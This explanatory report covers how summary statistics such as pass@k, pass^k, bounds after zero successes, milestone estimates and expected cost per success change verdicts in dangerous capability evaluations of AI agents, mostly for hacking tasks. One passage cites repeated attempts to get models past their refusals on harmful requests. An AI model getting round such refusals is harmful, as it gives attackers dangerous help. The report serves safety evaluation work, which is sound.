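# How the choice of summary statistic changes dangerous capability verdicts

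## From repeated runs to a verdict

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause severe harm, or help a person cause it, for example by breaking into a power company's network or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. AI developers, government institutes and independent groups run these tests, often before a model's release. Many of them now test agents, which are systems in which a language model works through a problem over many steps, issuing commands, reading the output and choosing what to do next. An agent that solves a problem on one try may fail on the next, so evaluators let it try several times, record the passes and failures, and summarize them in one number. Evaluators can defensibly calculate that number in more than one way, and their choice can determine which side of a danger threshold the model falls on.

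### What the number is for

Companies have tied decisions to such results through safety frameworks, which are published policies that link a model's capabilities to the precautions its developer must take. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an independent evaluation group, lists twelve companies with a framework. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or halt. Safeguards include tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to run the model elsewhere) and measures that stop users from getting dangerous help. Halting may mean holding back a release or stopping development.

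A threshold is based on a threat model, which describes who or what would cause the harm, by which steps, and with how many tries. The frameworks that METR compared deal most often with people who use AI to make biological weapons, people who use it to automate cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI development by doing expert-level research. The number of tries matters because an attacker who can fail a hundred times unnoticed needs far less from a model than one who would be exposed by the first failure.

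### Why the same agent passes and then fails

A task is one problem given to the agent, with a rule for deciding whether the agent solved it. For example, the task might be to repair a bug, and the repair counts if a set of automatic tests then passes. A run, or attempt, is one independent try at one task. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools and manages its steps. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, points out that a result reflects the model and scaffold together.

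Runs differ first because language models generate text partly by chance. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. In a chatbot, a different draw may change only the wording. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces the effect through an agent, where the text becomes a command, the command returns a result, and the result is added to what the model reads next. One different token can therefore leave two runs working from different information.

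*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the same agent on the same programming task, a small addition to the web framework Django. The runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. At the 94th they diverged, and the agent planned to search for the relevant component in the first run and to check the source code in the second. In the first run, it then looked inside a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory, saw more of the code and succeeded.

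The researchers had set the temperature to zero, which should have removed the randomness. Temperature controls how freely the software picks among the likely tokens, and at zero it always takes the most likely one. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from an AI company, explains why the output can still vary. Computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of the additions affects the sum. For example, 0.1 plus a huge number minus the same huge number comes to 0 or to 0.1, depending on which pair the machine takes first. The order can change with the number of requests that a server processes together, which depends on how many other people are using it at that moment. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the software picks.

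Setting the temperature to zero can also change the ability being measured, because an agent may perform better with some randomness. With one scaffold, Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, a model tuned for programming, solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

Other differences come from outside the model, such as when a web page changes, a database responds slowly, or a service rejects further requests for a minute. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) add sources within the evaluation setup itself: ambiguous instructions, rules on time limits and retries, and scoring that accepts approximate matches.

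Repeated runs of the same task can produce very different scores. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software and gives partial credit, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-claim task and 0.10 on another, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 on all three of its runs. Variance was highest on complex tasks that span several applications, where each extra decision gives runs another chance to diverge. Consistency also depends on the subject. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which repeated each configuration five times, reports a consistency of 0.86 for pass-or-fail outcomes over all its tasks but only 0.73 on one of them, which involved estimating redshifts.

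### The table of tasks by runs

When the runs are over, the evaluator has a table with a row for each task, a column for each run and a pass or fail in every cell. The table can be large. In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) had eight agents attempt each of 480 banking, consulting and law tasks eight times, giving 3,840 cells per agent.

Each row's number of passes divided by its number of runs gives the task's success rate, which estimates the probability that one run solves that task. The average of these rates over all the tasks is pass@1 (read "pass at one"). It estimates how likely the agent is to pass a randomly chosen task in one run. Pass@1 is the usual headline figure for agents, and according to Bjarnason and colleagues, most researchers compute it from a single column, having run each task once.

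An average doesn't show how the passes are spread across tasks. For example, imaginary Model A always solves five of ten tasks and never solves the other five, while imaginary Model B solves each of the ten half the time. Four runs of each might look like this.

**Model A**

| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Per-task success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | pass | 100% |
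| 2 | pass | pass | pass | pass | 100% |
| 3 | pass | pass | pass | pass | 100% |
| 4 | pass | pass | pass | pass | 100% |
| 5 | pass | pass | pass | pass | 100% |
| 6 | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0% |
| 7 | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0% |
| 8 | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0% |
| 9 | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0% |
| 10 | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0% |
| Tasks solved | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | pass@1 = 50% |

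**Model B**

| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Per-task success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | fail | pass | fail | 50% |
| 2 | fail | pass | fail | pass | 50% |
| 3 | pass | pass | fail | fail | 50% |
| 4 | fail | fail | pass | pass | 50% |
| 5 | pass | fail | fail | pass | 50% |
| 6 | fail | pass | pass | fail | 50% |
| 7 | pass | fail | pass | fail | 50% |
| 8 | pass | fail | fail | pass | 50% |
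| 9 | fail | pass | fail | pass | 50% |
| 10 | pass | fail | pass | fail | 50% |
| Tasks solved | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | pass@1 = 50% |

Both models score 50% on pass@1, and they have almost nothing else in common. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, supplies an exact way to put the difference. The variance of a set of results (their average squared distance from the mean) splits into two parts:

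total variance = variance between tasks + average variance within a task

If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, both models have a total variance of 0.25. Model A's variance is all between tasks, because it always passes some tasks and always fails the others, while model B's is all within tasks, because its success rate is one half on every task (author's calculation). One run per task is not enough to separate the two parts. A second run nearly always reveals that model B's results vary, since the chance of it repeating its first result on all ten tasks is 1 in 1,024 (author's calculation).

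Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, and the mixture varies from test to test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes two sets of questions on which a group of language models averaged about 83%. The models were more consistent on each question, and the questions differed more from one another, on word problems about small tables of data than on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. The results on the word problems are therefore closer to model A.

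The choice of statistic also changes which of two agents looks stronger in the results of Vidgen and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro tie at 18.4% pass@1. Gemini solved 37.3% of the tasks at least once in eight runs, against 34.0% for Claude, but Claude solved 8.8% of them on all eight runs, against 6.5% for Gemini. The confidence intervals for the at-least-once figures overlap widely, so that gap may be due to chance.

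### The quantity and the estimate

Models A and B are hypothetical, so their success rates are known. An evaluator of a real agent sees only a table of results, never the true rates, and has to distinguish the quantity of interest from the estimate the table allows.

Too few runs are one reason the two differ. With four runs per task, there is about a 74% chance that model B passes all four or fails all four on at least one of its ten tasks, making that task look like one of model A's (author's calculation). Whole-table averages also vary from run to run. Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve configurations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each on the same 500 tasks, and the gap between a configuration's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. They calculate that, at the typical level of noise, it takes about nine runs per agent to reliably detect a true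 improvement of two percentage points.

The choice of tasks also adds uncertainty. NIST separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Someone worried about cyberattacks usually cares about the wider universe, since the practice networks in a test are stand-ins for real ones. Suppose the ten tasks are drawn at random from a large pool, and each imaginary model keeps to its pattern across that pool. As an estimate for the whole pool, Model A's score has a standard error of about 16 percentage points no matter how many times the runs are repeated, and reducing it requires more tasks. Model B's standard error is the same with one run per task but falls below 6 points with eight (author's calculation).

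A table can also understate a model's capability because of poor elicitation, which is the effort put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, scaffolds, compute or fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples). *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that agents solved about 8% of the tasks in one hacking suite only once they could use 10 million tokens or more. Under a lower cap, those successes would have appeared in the table as failures. Broken tasks can also produce a row of failures, and Anthropic warns that they are the usual cause when a leading model fails a task on all of many runs. Model A's five blank rows could reflect a real limit on its capability, too low a token cap or broken tasks, and someone has to read the records of the runs to find out which.

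### From the table to a decision

The evaluator computes a summary statistic from the table, someone compares it with a capability threshold, and the comparison informs a decision about safeguards, release or a halt. None of these steps is automatic, and because most frameworks do not rely heavily on numerical benchmarks (METR names xAI and Magic as exceptions), people must judge what score on which tasks would amount to the ability that the threshold describes.

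The choice of statistic comes before that judgement and gets less attention. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to fit the statistic to the purpose, for example mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment. It also notes that how evaluators combine repeated attempts at an item affects what they are measuring. Agent evaluations are formally outside its scope, but it notes that many of its practices apply to them.

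Suppose a developer decides that solving seven of the ten tasks above would amount to a dangerous hacking ability. On pass@1, both models are below that threshold. If a task counts as solved when any of its four runs succeeded, the same results still give model A five tasks but give model B ten, which puts model B above the threshold. If a task counts only when all four runs succeeded, model A still has five and model B has zero.

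Evaluators who want more than the average can use four kinds of statistic. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs solves a task, averaged over tasks. Pass^k is the probability that all k runs solve a task, also averaged over tasks. Worst-case success is the highest success rate found over a stated set of conditions, such as several prompts or scaffolds. It is called "worst-case" because high success is the bad outcome for someone worried about the capability. A time horizon is the task length, measured in the time a skilled person would need, at which a fitted curve predicts a set success rate, commonly 50% or 80%. Pass@k and pass^k distinguish models A and B whenever k is more than one. The tables don't include the data needed for the other two. Worst-case success requires each model's results under other conditions, and a time horizon requires the time a skilled person would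 need for each of the ten tasks.

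## At least one success in k attempts

Pass@k, the average chance of at least one success in k attempts, suits worries about someone who can keep trying and needs only one success. The agent misses a task only if every attempt fails. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. For a single task, then:

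probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Model A always solves five of its ten tasks and never solves the other five. Extra attempts don't change its results, so its pass@10 is 50%. Model B has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Its chance of failing a given task ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, so its pass@10 is 99.9% (author's calculations).

The evaluator has to apply the formula to each task and then average the results. Both models average 50% on one attempt, so putting that average into the formula would give 99.9% for both. Real agents fall between these two models. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, with one of their two scaffolds, solved 34.4% of tasks in one attempt and 52.9% within five. If it had a 34.4% chance on every task, it would have solved 88% within five attempts (author's calculation). The shortfall means there is a large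 share of tasks that this agent almost never solves.

### Origins in code generation

Researchers developed the statistic for models that write computer programs. Kulal and colleagues (2019) generated k programs per problem, ran each against a set of tests, and counted the problem as solved if any program passed. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) adopted the statistic for Codex, an early OpenAI programming model. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100. On three example problems in the paper, a single attempt succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With 100 attempts, success is practically certain on the first two and has a 39% chance on the third (author's calculation).

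The best settings for the model depend on k. Chen and colleagues found that one small version of Codex had its highest pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and its highest pass@100 at 0.8. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, so at least one is more likely to work. An evaluator who tunes an agent for single attempts will probably understate its pass@100.

### Estimating pass@k from n runs

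Running each task more than five times and using all the runs gives a better measure of pass@5. The obvious method, running each task five times and checking for a success, gives only a yes or a no per task, so the result is noisy.

A recent test supplies an example. NIST gave Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, ten attempts at a simulated corporate network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. It succeeded once. There are 252 ways to choose five runs out of ten, and 126 of them leave out the successful run. Half of the possible groups of five therefore contain a success, and the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. For n runs with c successes, the general formula is:

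estimated pass@k for one task = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) stands for the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole evaluation equals the true value. Any group of k different runs is a set of k independent attempts, so it contains only failures with probability (1 − p)^k. The second term of the formula is the share of such groups that contain only failures, so its average is also (1 − p)^k.

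Chen and colleagues showed that putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k consistently underestimates pass@k. Here, the observed rate of 10% gives 41% for five attempts. The method is equivalent to drawing five runs out of the ten and putting each one back before the next draw, so one failed run can count several times, whereas five real attempts would all be separate runs.

If an agent's true success rate is 10%, its true pass@5 is 41%. The shortcut gives that figure only when ten runs produce exactly one success, which happens 39% of the time. Ten runs produce no successes 35% of the time and two or more 26% of the time. Averaged over all these outcomes, the shortcut gives 35%, while the unbiased estimator gives 41% (author's calculation).

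An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives the exact variance of the unbiased pass@k estimate. With a true success rate of 10%, ten runs and k = 5, the formula gives a standard error of 33 percentage points for a single task. Averaging over 100 similar tasks would cut it to about 3 points (author's calculations). Pass@k can therefore be informative for a large set of tasks even when the figure for a single task is close to a guess.

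### What zero successes show

If no run succeeds, the estimate of pass@k is zero for every k. Milletarì and Kundu point out that the usual estimate of the standard error is then also zero. An evaluator who follows the formulas will report 0% ± 0%, even though the agent may be able to do the task.

An upper limit on the success rate is more useful. An agent with success rate p per run fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − p)^10, which falls to 5% when p is about 26%. Ten failures therefore give a 95% upper limit of about 26%. At that limit, an attacker who ran the agent ten more times would have a 95% chance of at least one success (author's calculation).

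After n failures and no successes, the 95% upper limit on the chance of at least one success in k further attempts is 1 − 0.05^(k/n). After a hundred failures, the limit is 3% for one attempt and 26% for ten. An evaluator would need 585 failures without a success to get the limit for ten attempts below 5%. Spreading the runs over more tasks lowers the limit only for the average success rate. If an agent fails ten times on each of twenty tasks, the limit is about 1.5% for its average success rate but 26% for its success rate on any single task (author's calculations).

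These limits also assume that the scoring would have registered a success. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-70B-Instruct attempt 128 grade-school mathematics problems 10,000 times each. Only one problem had no attempt scored as a success, and its answer key turned out to be wrong.

### Why pass@k keeps rising

On most tests, pass@k keeps rising long after the first few attempts. Brown and colleagues measured it up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On competitive programming problems, Gemma-2B, a small Google model, rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. An agent built on DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs in one attempt and 56% within 250. The best single-attempt result on those bugs at the time was 43%, from a system that used stronger models.

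In many cases, pass@k rose by a similar amount each time the number of attempts grew tenfold. This is puzzling at first, because on any single task the chance that every attempt fails, (1 − p)^k, shrinks exponentially with k and should soon be negligible.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) resolved the puzzle by examining how success rates vary between tasks. The table gives the chance of at least one success on each of five imaginary tasks, where each task's success rate differs from the next by a factor of ten (author's calculation).

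| Attempts | Task at 50% | Task at 5% | Task at 0.5% | Task at 0.05% | Task at 0.005% | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.005% | 11% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 29% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% | 39% | 5% | 0.5% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 39% | 5% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 39% | 88% |

With k attempts, an agent has probably solved the tasks with success rates well above 1/k and probably has not solved those with rates well below it. As k increases, each task goes from nearly certain to be unsolved to nearly certain to be solved over a fairly short stretch of the table. The average rises steadily because harder tasks make this transition at larger values of k.

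Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the average failure rate across tasks falls as a power law, in proportion to k^(−b), if the share of tasks with success rates below x shrinks in proportion to x^b as x approaches zero. Under mild conditions, a power law in the average also implies such a tail of very hard tasks. For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1).

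They checked the account on mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that attackers had repeatedly sent to AI models in varied forms to try to get past their refusals. For each request, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over requests, it fell as a power law for most models. It fell faster than a power law for Llama 3 8B, which had no tail of very hard cases because attackers got past its refusals on every request within the number of tries allowed.

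A pass@k curve that rises with k is limited evidence of ability. Brown and colleagues note that a model that gives every possible text some probability, however small, would eventually solve every problem. At practical numbers of attempts, some models do stay at zero. For example, none of the eight Pythia models solved any of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts. Still, a high pass@k means little until the reader knows k and the cost of that many attempts.

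### Extrapolating past the runs

Evaluators often run a task far fewer times than an attacker might attempt it. The unbiased estimator needs at least k runs, so it can't estimate pass@1,000 from 16. One alternative is to fit a curve to pass@k at small k and extend it to larger k. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution to the success rates of the individual tasks and calculate pass@k from that. On simulated data, where they knew the true exponent of the power law, their method estimated it with about a tenth of the relative error of curve fitting.

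Both methods assume a shape for the part of the distribution that the runs barely sample. Tasks with success rates of one in a thousand and one in a million will both nearly always yield zero successes in 16 runs. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63% for the first task and 0.1% for the second (author's calculation).

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, treated the tasks as a random sample from a larger pool and asked what an evaluator could learn from how many tasks had zero successes in n runs, how many had one, and so on. These counts determine pass@k for k up to n. For larger k, except in special cases, a range of pass@k values fits the counts equally well. Running each task more times narrows that range, but adding more tasks does not.

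They then applied this to Brown and colleagues' published data, which has 10,000 attempts per problem. The table compares the pass@1,000 values that would be compatible with 16 runs per problem against the value from the full data (author's conversion from failure rates).

| Test | Model | Compatible with 16 runs | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Llama-3-8B | 83.2% to 99.9% | 93.3% |
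| Competition mathematics | Llama-3-70B | 92.5% to 99.997% | 96.9% |
| Grade-school mathematics | Llama-3-70B | 99.5% to 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Competitive programming | Llama-3-70B | 22.5% to 49.7% | 28.7% |

Singh and Singh emphasize the failure rates, where the top of the range is between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the bottom. For a danger threshold, the gap in percentage points can matter more. Competitive programming has the smallest ratio but the widest gap, 27 points. If a developer had set its threshold at 40%, 16 runs per problem could not have shown which side the model fell on, even with unlimited problems.

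With 64 runs per problem, the ranges become narrow in all four cases, again assuming enough problems to make the counts exact. A forecast can still be wrong. The researchers fitted a standard model, the beta-binomial, which assumes that success rates follow one flexible family of curves. On grade-school mathematics it predicted a failure rate of 0.001% after 1,000 attempts, while the data suggested about 0.2%. On the other three tests it predicted too much failure, so an evaluator could not correct the error by always adjusting in the same direction.

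Even 10,000 attempts leave some doubt about the true success rate. Llama-3-70B never solved 87 of the 140 competitive programming problems. If its true success rate on those 87 is exactly zero, the average failure rate across all 140 after 1,000 attempts is 71.3%. Adding half a success and half a failure to each problem's results, a common statistical convention, lowers the figure to 67.8%. Singh and Singh recommend that evaluators report direct estimates separately from forecasts and state the assumptions behind each forecast.

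### Estimating successes too rare to observe

An agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per run needs 10,000 runs on average to succeed once, and each run of a long task can take hours. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) proposed two ways to avoid needing so many runs.

The milestone method divides a task into stages. The evaluator starts the agent at each stage as if it had completed the earlier ones, measures how often it passes, and multiplies the pass rates to estimate the overall success rate. Suppose a task has two stages and the agent passes each 10% of the time, so its overall success rate is 1%. A hundred full runs have a 37% chance of producing no successes. A hundred runs of each stage would yield about ten passes per stage and reduce the standard error of the overall estimate from 1.0 to 0.4 percentage points (author's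 calculation).

When the agent can't get through a stage, the expert best-of-N method measures how much help it needs. At each step, the model proposes N actions, the evaluator ranks them by the probability the model gave them, and an expert picks the highest-ranked one that seems to make progress. Choosing the action ranked i multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third.

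In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested both methods on ten tasks that agents could solve often enough to check the estimates, running each task 100 times from start to finish. The milestone estimates agreed with the measured success rates on nine of the ten tasks when a run counted as successful only if the agent passed every milestone in order. When they counted any run that reached the right final answer, the estimates were too low on all ten tasks, and on seven the measured rate fell outside the method's 97.5% confidence interval.

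The milestone method can underestimate an agent's success rate because agents can often reach the goal by a route that skips or reorders the milestones. A program with several bugs, for instance, may have no natural order for fixing them. On a task about quantities of freon, the agent got the right answer 91% of the time, but the milestone method estimated 56%.

The expert method did far worse. Its largest possible factor is 1/2, so the estimate at least halves at every step, even steps that the agent would always get right unaided. In one of the ten tasks, the agent only had to keep doubling a number. It succeeded 96% of the time, but the estimate was 0.4%, which is what eight halvings give (author's calculation). Højmark and colleagues argue that no conversion formula can correct this, because adding trivial steps to an easy task lowers its estimate to that of a hard one while hardly changing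 the real success rate.

Underestimating a dangerous capability makes an agent look safer than it is. But there is little evidence on very rare successes, because the agents solved nine of the ten tasks at least a quarter of the time. On the remaining task, the measured success rate was 3% and the milestone estimate was 0.1%. Højmark and colleagues suggest borrowing better methods from fields such as reliability engineering, which has long estimated the chance of rare failures.

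### Independent attempts and recognizable successes

The formula for pass@k assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Evaluators can come close to this by resetting the environment and giving the agent no memory of earlier runs, as Brown and colleagues did. Even then, if all ten runs fail but a server outage spoiled six of them, the failures contain much less information than the calculation of the upper limit assumes. Outside the laboratory, an attacker can learn from a failed attempt and do better than pass@k predicts, or a defender can notice the attempt and block the next one.

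Pass@k also assumes that someone can tell which attempt worked. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score an agent would get if an oracle who already knew the tests picked its best attempt. A fine-tuned version of Codex solved 77.5% of problems when the researchers used the tests to pick from 100 attempts, and 44.5% when they picked the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability per token.

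The gap between producing a correct answer and identifying it can widen with more attempts. On competition mathematics, Brown and colleagues increased the number of attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 100 to 10,000, and the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. When they selected answers without the answer key, by majority vote or with a second model trained to rate answers, the largest improvement in the share solved over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. An intruder can tell when a password works, but a novice with 100 protocols for growing a virus may have no way to pick out the sound one, in which case pass@100 would overstate the danger.

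Scoring errors build up in the same way. If the automatic check wrongly passes 1% of failed runs, it adds at most one percentage point to pass@1, but it raises pass@100 from 0% to 63% on a task that the agent can never solve (author's calculation). In practice, checks can be unreliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the software bugs in their test had checks that gave inconsistent verdicts on the same solution.

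### Current use in dangerous capability evaluations

Bjarnason and colleagues call pass@k an optimistic bound on what an agent can do. Such a bound is useful to evaluators of dangerous capabilities because attackers can retry, and because a rare success may reflect an ability that further training could make dependable. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after additional training on business tasks. The training clearly raised pass@1, for example from 48% to 62% on banking support, but the two versions were almost indistinguishable on pass@20. The original model could already solve most of what the trained one could, but less often. Milletarì and Kundu caution that pass@k does not predict or limit what a model can do after training.

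Evaluators often report how many tasks a model solved at least once. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a report on an OpenAI model by the AI security firm Irregular, does this for three sets of hacking challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges that involve breaking into real, current software and devices, 7 of 11 long attack scenarios, and all 22 shorter exercises of medium or high difficulty.

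Irregular also gives average success rates for the last two sets, and these are much less alarming. The model succeeded in 28% of its attempts at the long scenarios. On the shorter exercises, it averaged 98% for attacks on simulated networks, 91% for finding and exploiting software flaws, and 56% for evading detection. If a developer set its threshold at half of the long scenarios, the model would be above it based on scenarios solved at least once (7 of 11) but below it based on average success rate (28%). Drawing on both kinds of figure, Irregular concludes that the model has capabilities relevant to misuse, including finding and exploiting serious unknown flaws in real systems, but remains unreliable at carrying out many kinds of operation from start to finish.

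A count of tasks solved at least once estimates pass@k, where k is the number of runs per task, so it tends to grow as the evaluator makes more attempts. Irregular doesn't report the number of runs alongside the counts in its article. Small differences between such counts are also weak evidence of a difference in capability. GPT-5.6 Sol solved one long scenario that its predecessor, GPT-5.5, did not. If two models each had a 5% chance of solving a scenario on each attempt and made ten attempts each, there would be a 48% chance that exactly one of them solved it (author's calculation).

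NIST concluded that Kimi K3 is capable of attacking small, poorly defended company networks on its own, based on one success in ten attempts to take over a simulated network. The UK's AISI built that network and estimates that a person would need 20 hours to take it over. It reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts. If the two institutes' setups were comparable, the models tie on pass@10, at an estimated 100% each, but Mythos Preview leads by 92% to 50% on pass@5 and by 30% to 10% on pass@1. With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals for the success rate per attempt range from 7% to 65% for Mythos Preview and from 0.3% to 45% for Kimi K3 (author's calculations).

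## Cost per success and the compute allowed

NIST and AISI each stopped at ten attempts, but that number does not reflect a limit on attackers. The choice of k in pass@k is arbitrary unless it is tied to such a limit, which for someone who can retry freely is usually money. An attacker with a budget of B dollars can make k = B/c runs at c dollars each. If an agent succeeds on 1% of its runs, an attacker with $1,000 is almost certain to get a success at $1 a run but has about a 10% chance at $100 a run (author's calculation).

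### Expected cost per success

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes a statistic that needs no k. Expected cost per success is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeeded. On a single task, an agent with success rate p needs 1/p independent attempts on average to succeed once, so:

expected cost per success = average cost per run / p

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) had already defined the same ratio for models answering questions in subjects such as arithmetic, science and mathematics.

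Irregular gives two examples from its hacking challenges. In the first, the agent has to exploit a mistake in how a program uses encryption. In the second, it has to move between machines inside a network and exploit a publicly known flaw.

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused encryption | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
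| Movement through a network | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Failed runs account for most of the spending. A successful run stops when the agent reaches its goal, while a failed one can continue to the step limit, which was 100 on the first challenge and 1,000 on the second.

$1,000 buys about 262 tries at the first challenge, enough for about a 99% chance of at least one success, even though the 1.7% success rate per try looks like near-inability. The second challenge has a higher success rate, but the same sum buys only 24 tries and a 64% chance (author's calculations). Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved when the success rate is slim but the cost of a success is manageable.

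The $224 is an average. An attacker who spends that much has a 63% chance of success, and would have to spend about $670 for a 95% chance. Estimates based on few successes are also imprecise. Irregular doesn't state how many runs it made, but a rate of 4.16% fits one success in 24. If those were the actual counts, the 95% confidence interval for the cost per success on the second challenge is about $190 to $38,000 (author's calculations).

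As with pass@k, the evaluator has to calculate cost per success separately for each task. Suppose each run of the imaginary models A and B costs $10. Pooling all the runs amounts to dividing the cost per run by pass@1, which gives $20 per success for both models. When calculated separately for each task, model B's cost per success is $20 on every task, while model A's is $10 on the five tasks it can solve and infinite on the other five (author's calculations).

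Token prices don't reliably predict cost per success. In *OpenRUA* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest price per token of the models compared but cost $93.30 per success, compared with $18.90 and $11.20 for the others. An evaluator who tests only the most capable model, or only the one with the cheapest tokens, may miss the model with the lowest cost per success.

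### Limits of the measure

Irregular acknowledges that costs differ by actor. A skilled group that has built good tools may pay less per attempt than the evaluator did, and an amateur who can't reproduce the evaluator's scaffold may pay more. Test networks also often lack the active defenses and monitoring of live systems, and those protections would change both the success rate and the cost. Irregular recommends a safety margin to account for these differences.

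Some failures also prevent further attempts. An attacker who faces this risk depends on the chance of success within the first few attempts, not on the average cost per success.

Irregular sells evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in how developers evaluate models. Irregular's *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities* says that OpenAI brought it in to test GPT-5. Irregular's proposal implies more runs and longer ones. The arithmetic is correct regardless, but whether $965 is a manageable cost depends on a judgement about attackers, which a developer should make for itself.

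### Agents with larger budgets

The cost of a run depends on when the evaluator stops it. Most evaluators cap the tokens, steps or time an agent may use. AISI studied the effect of a much higher token cap than usual in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested three generations of models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five sets of tasks. They added AISI's existing results for ten models on 71 short hacking exercises and for five models on a simulated corporate network. The study covers twelve models in all.

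The caps ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens per run on the five main tests, and were 50 million on the hacking exercises and 100 million on the network. They include both the tokens a model reads and those it writes. When a run's history grew too long for the model to read at once, the software replaced earlier steps with a summary written by the model. The agent could submit up to 999 answers per run. On the main tests, it made five runs per task with feedback on whether each answer was right and five without.

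The table shows the average gain from raising the cap from the top of its usual range to the study's level.

| Test | Usual cap (tokens) | Study's cap (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
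| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the token caps were already high. AISI reports that raising the cap from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these tests by about 25%. The FrontierMath result is based on only twelve tasks. On the hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even those scores understate what the models could do with more tokens.

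A "single run" in this study contains many tries. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, even when the agent didn't know which one. Repeated submissions added 6 to 17 percentage points, depending on the test. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most tests. Counting any correct submission suits hacking, because an attacker can usually see that an exploit has worked.

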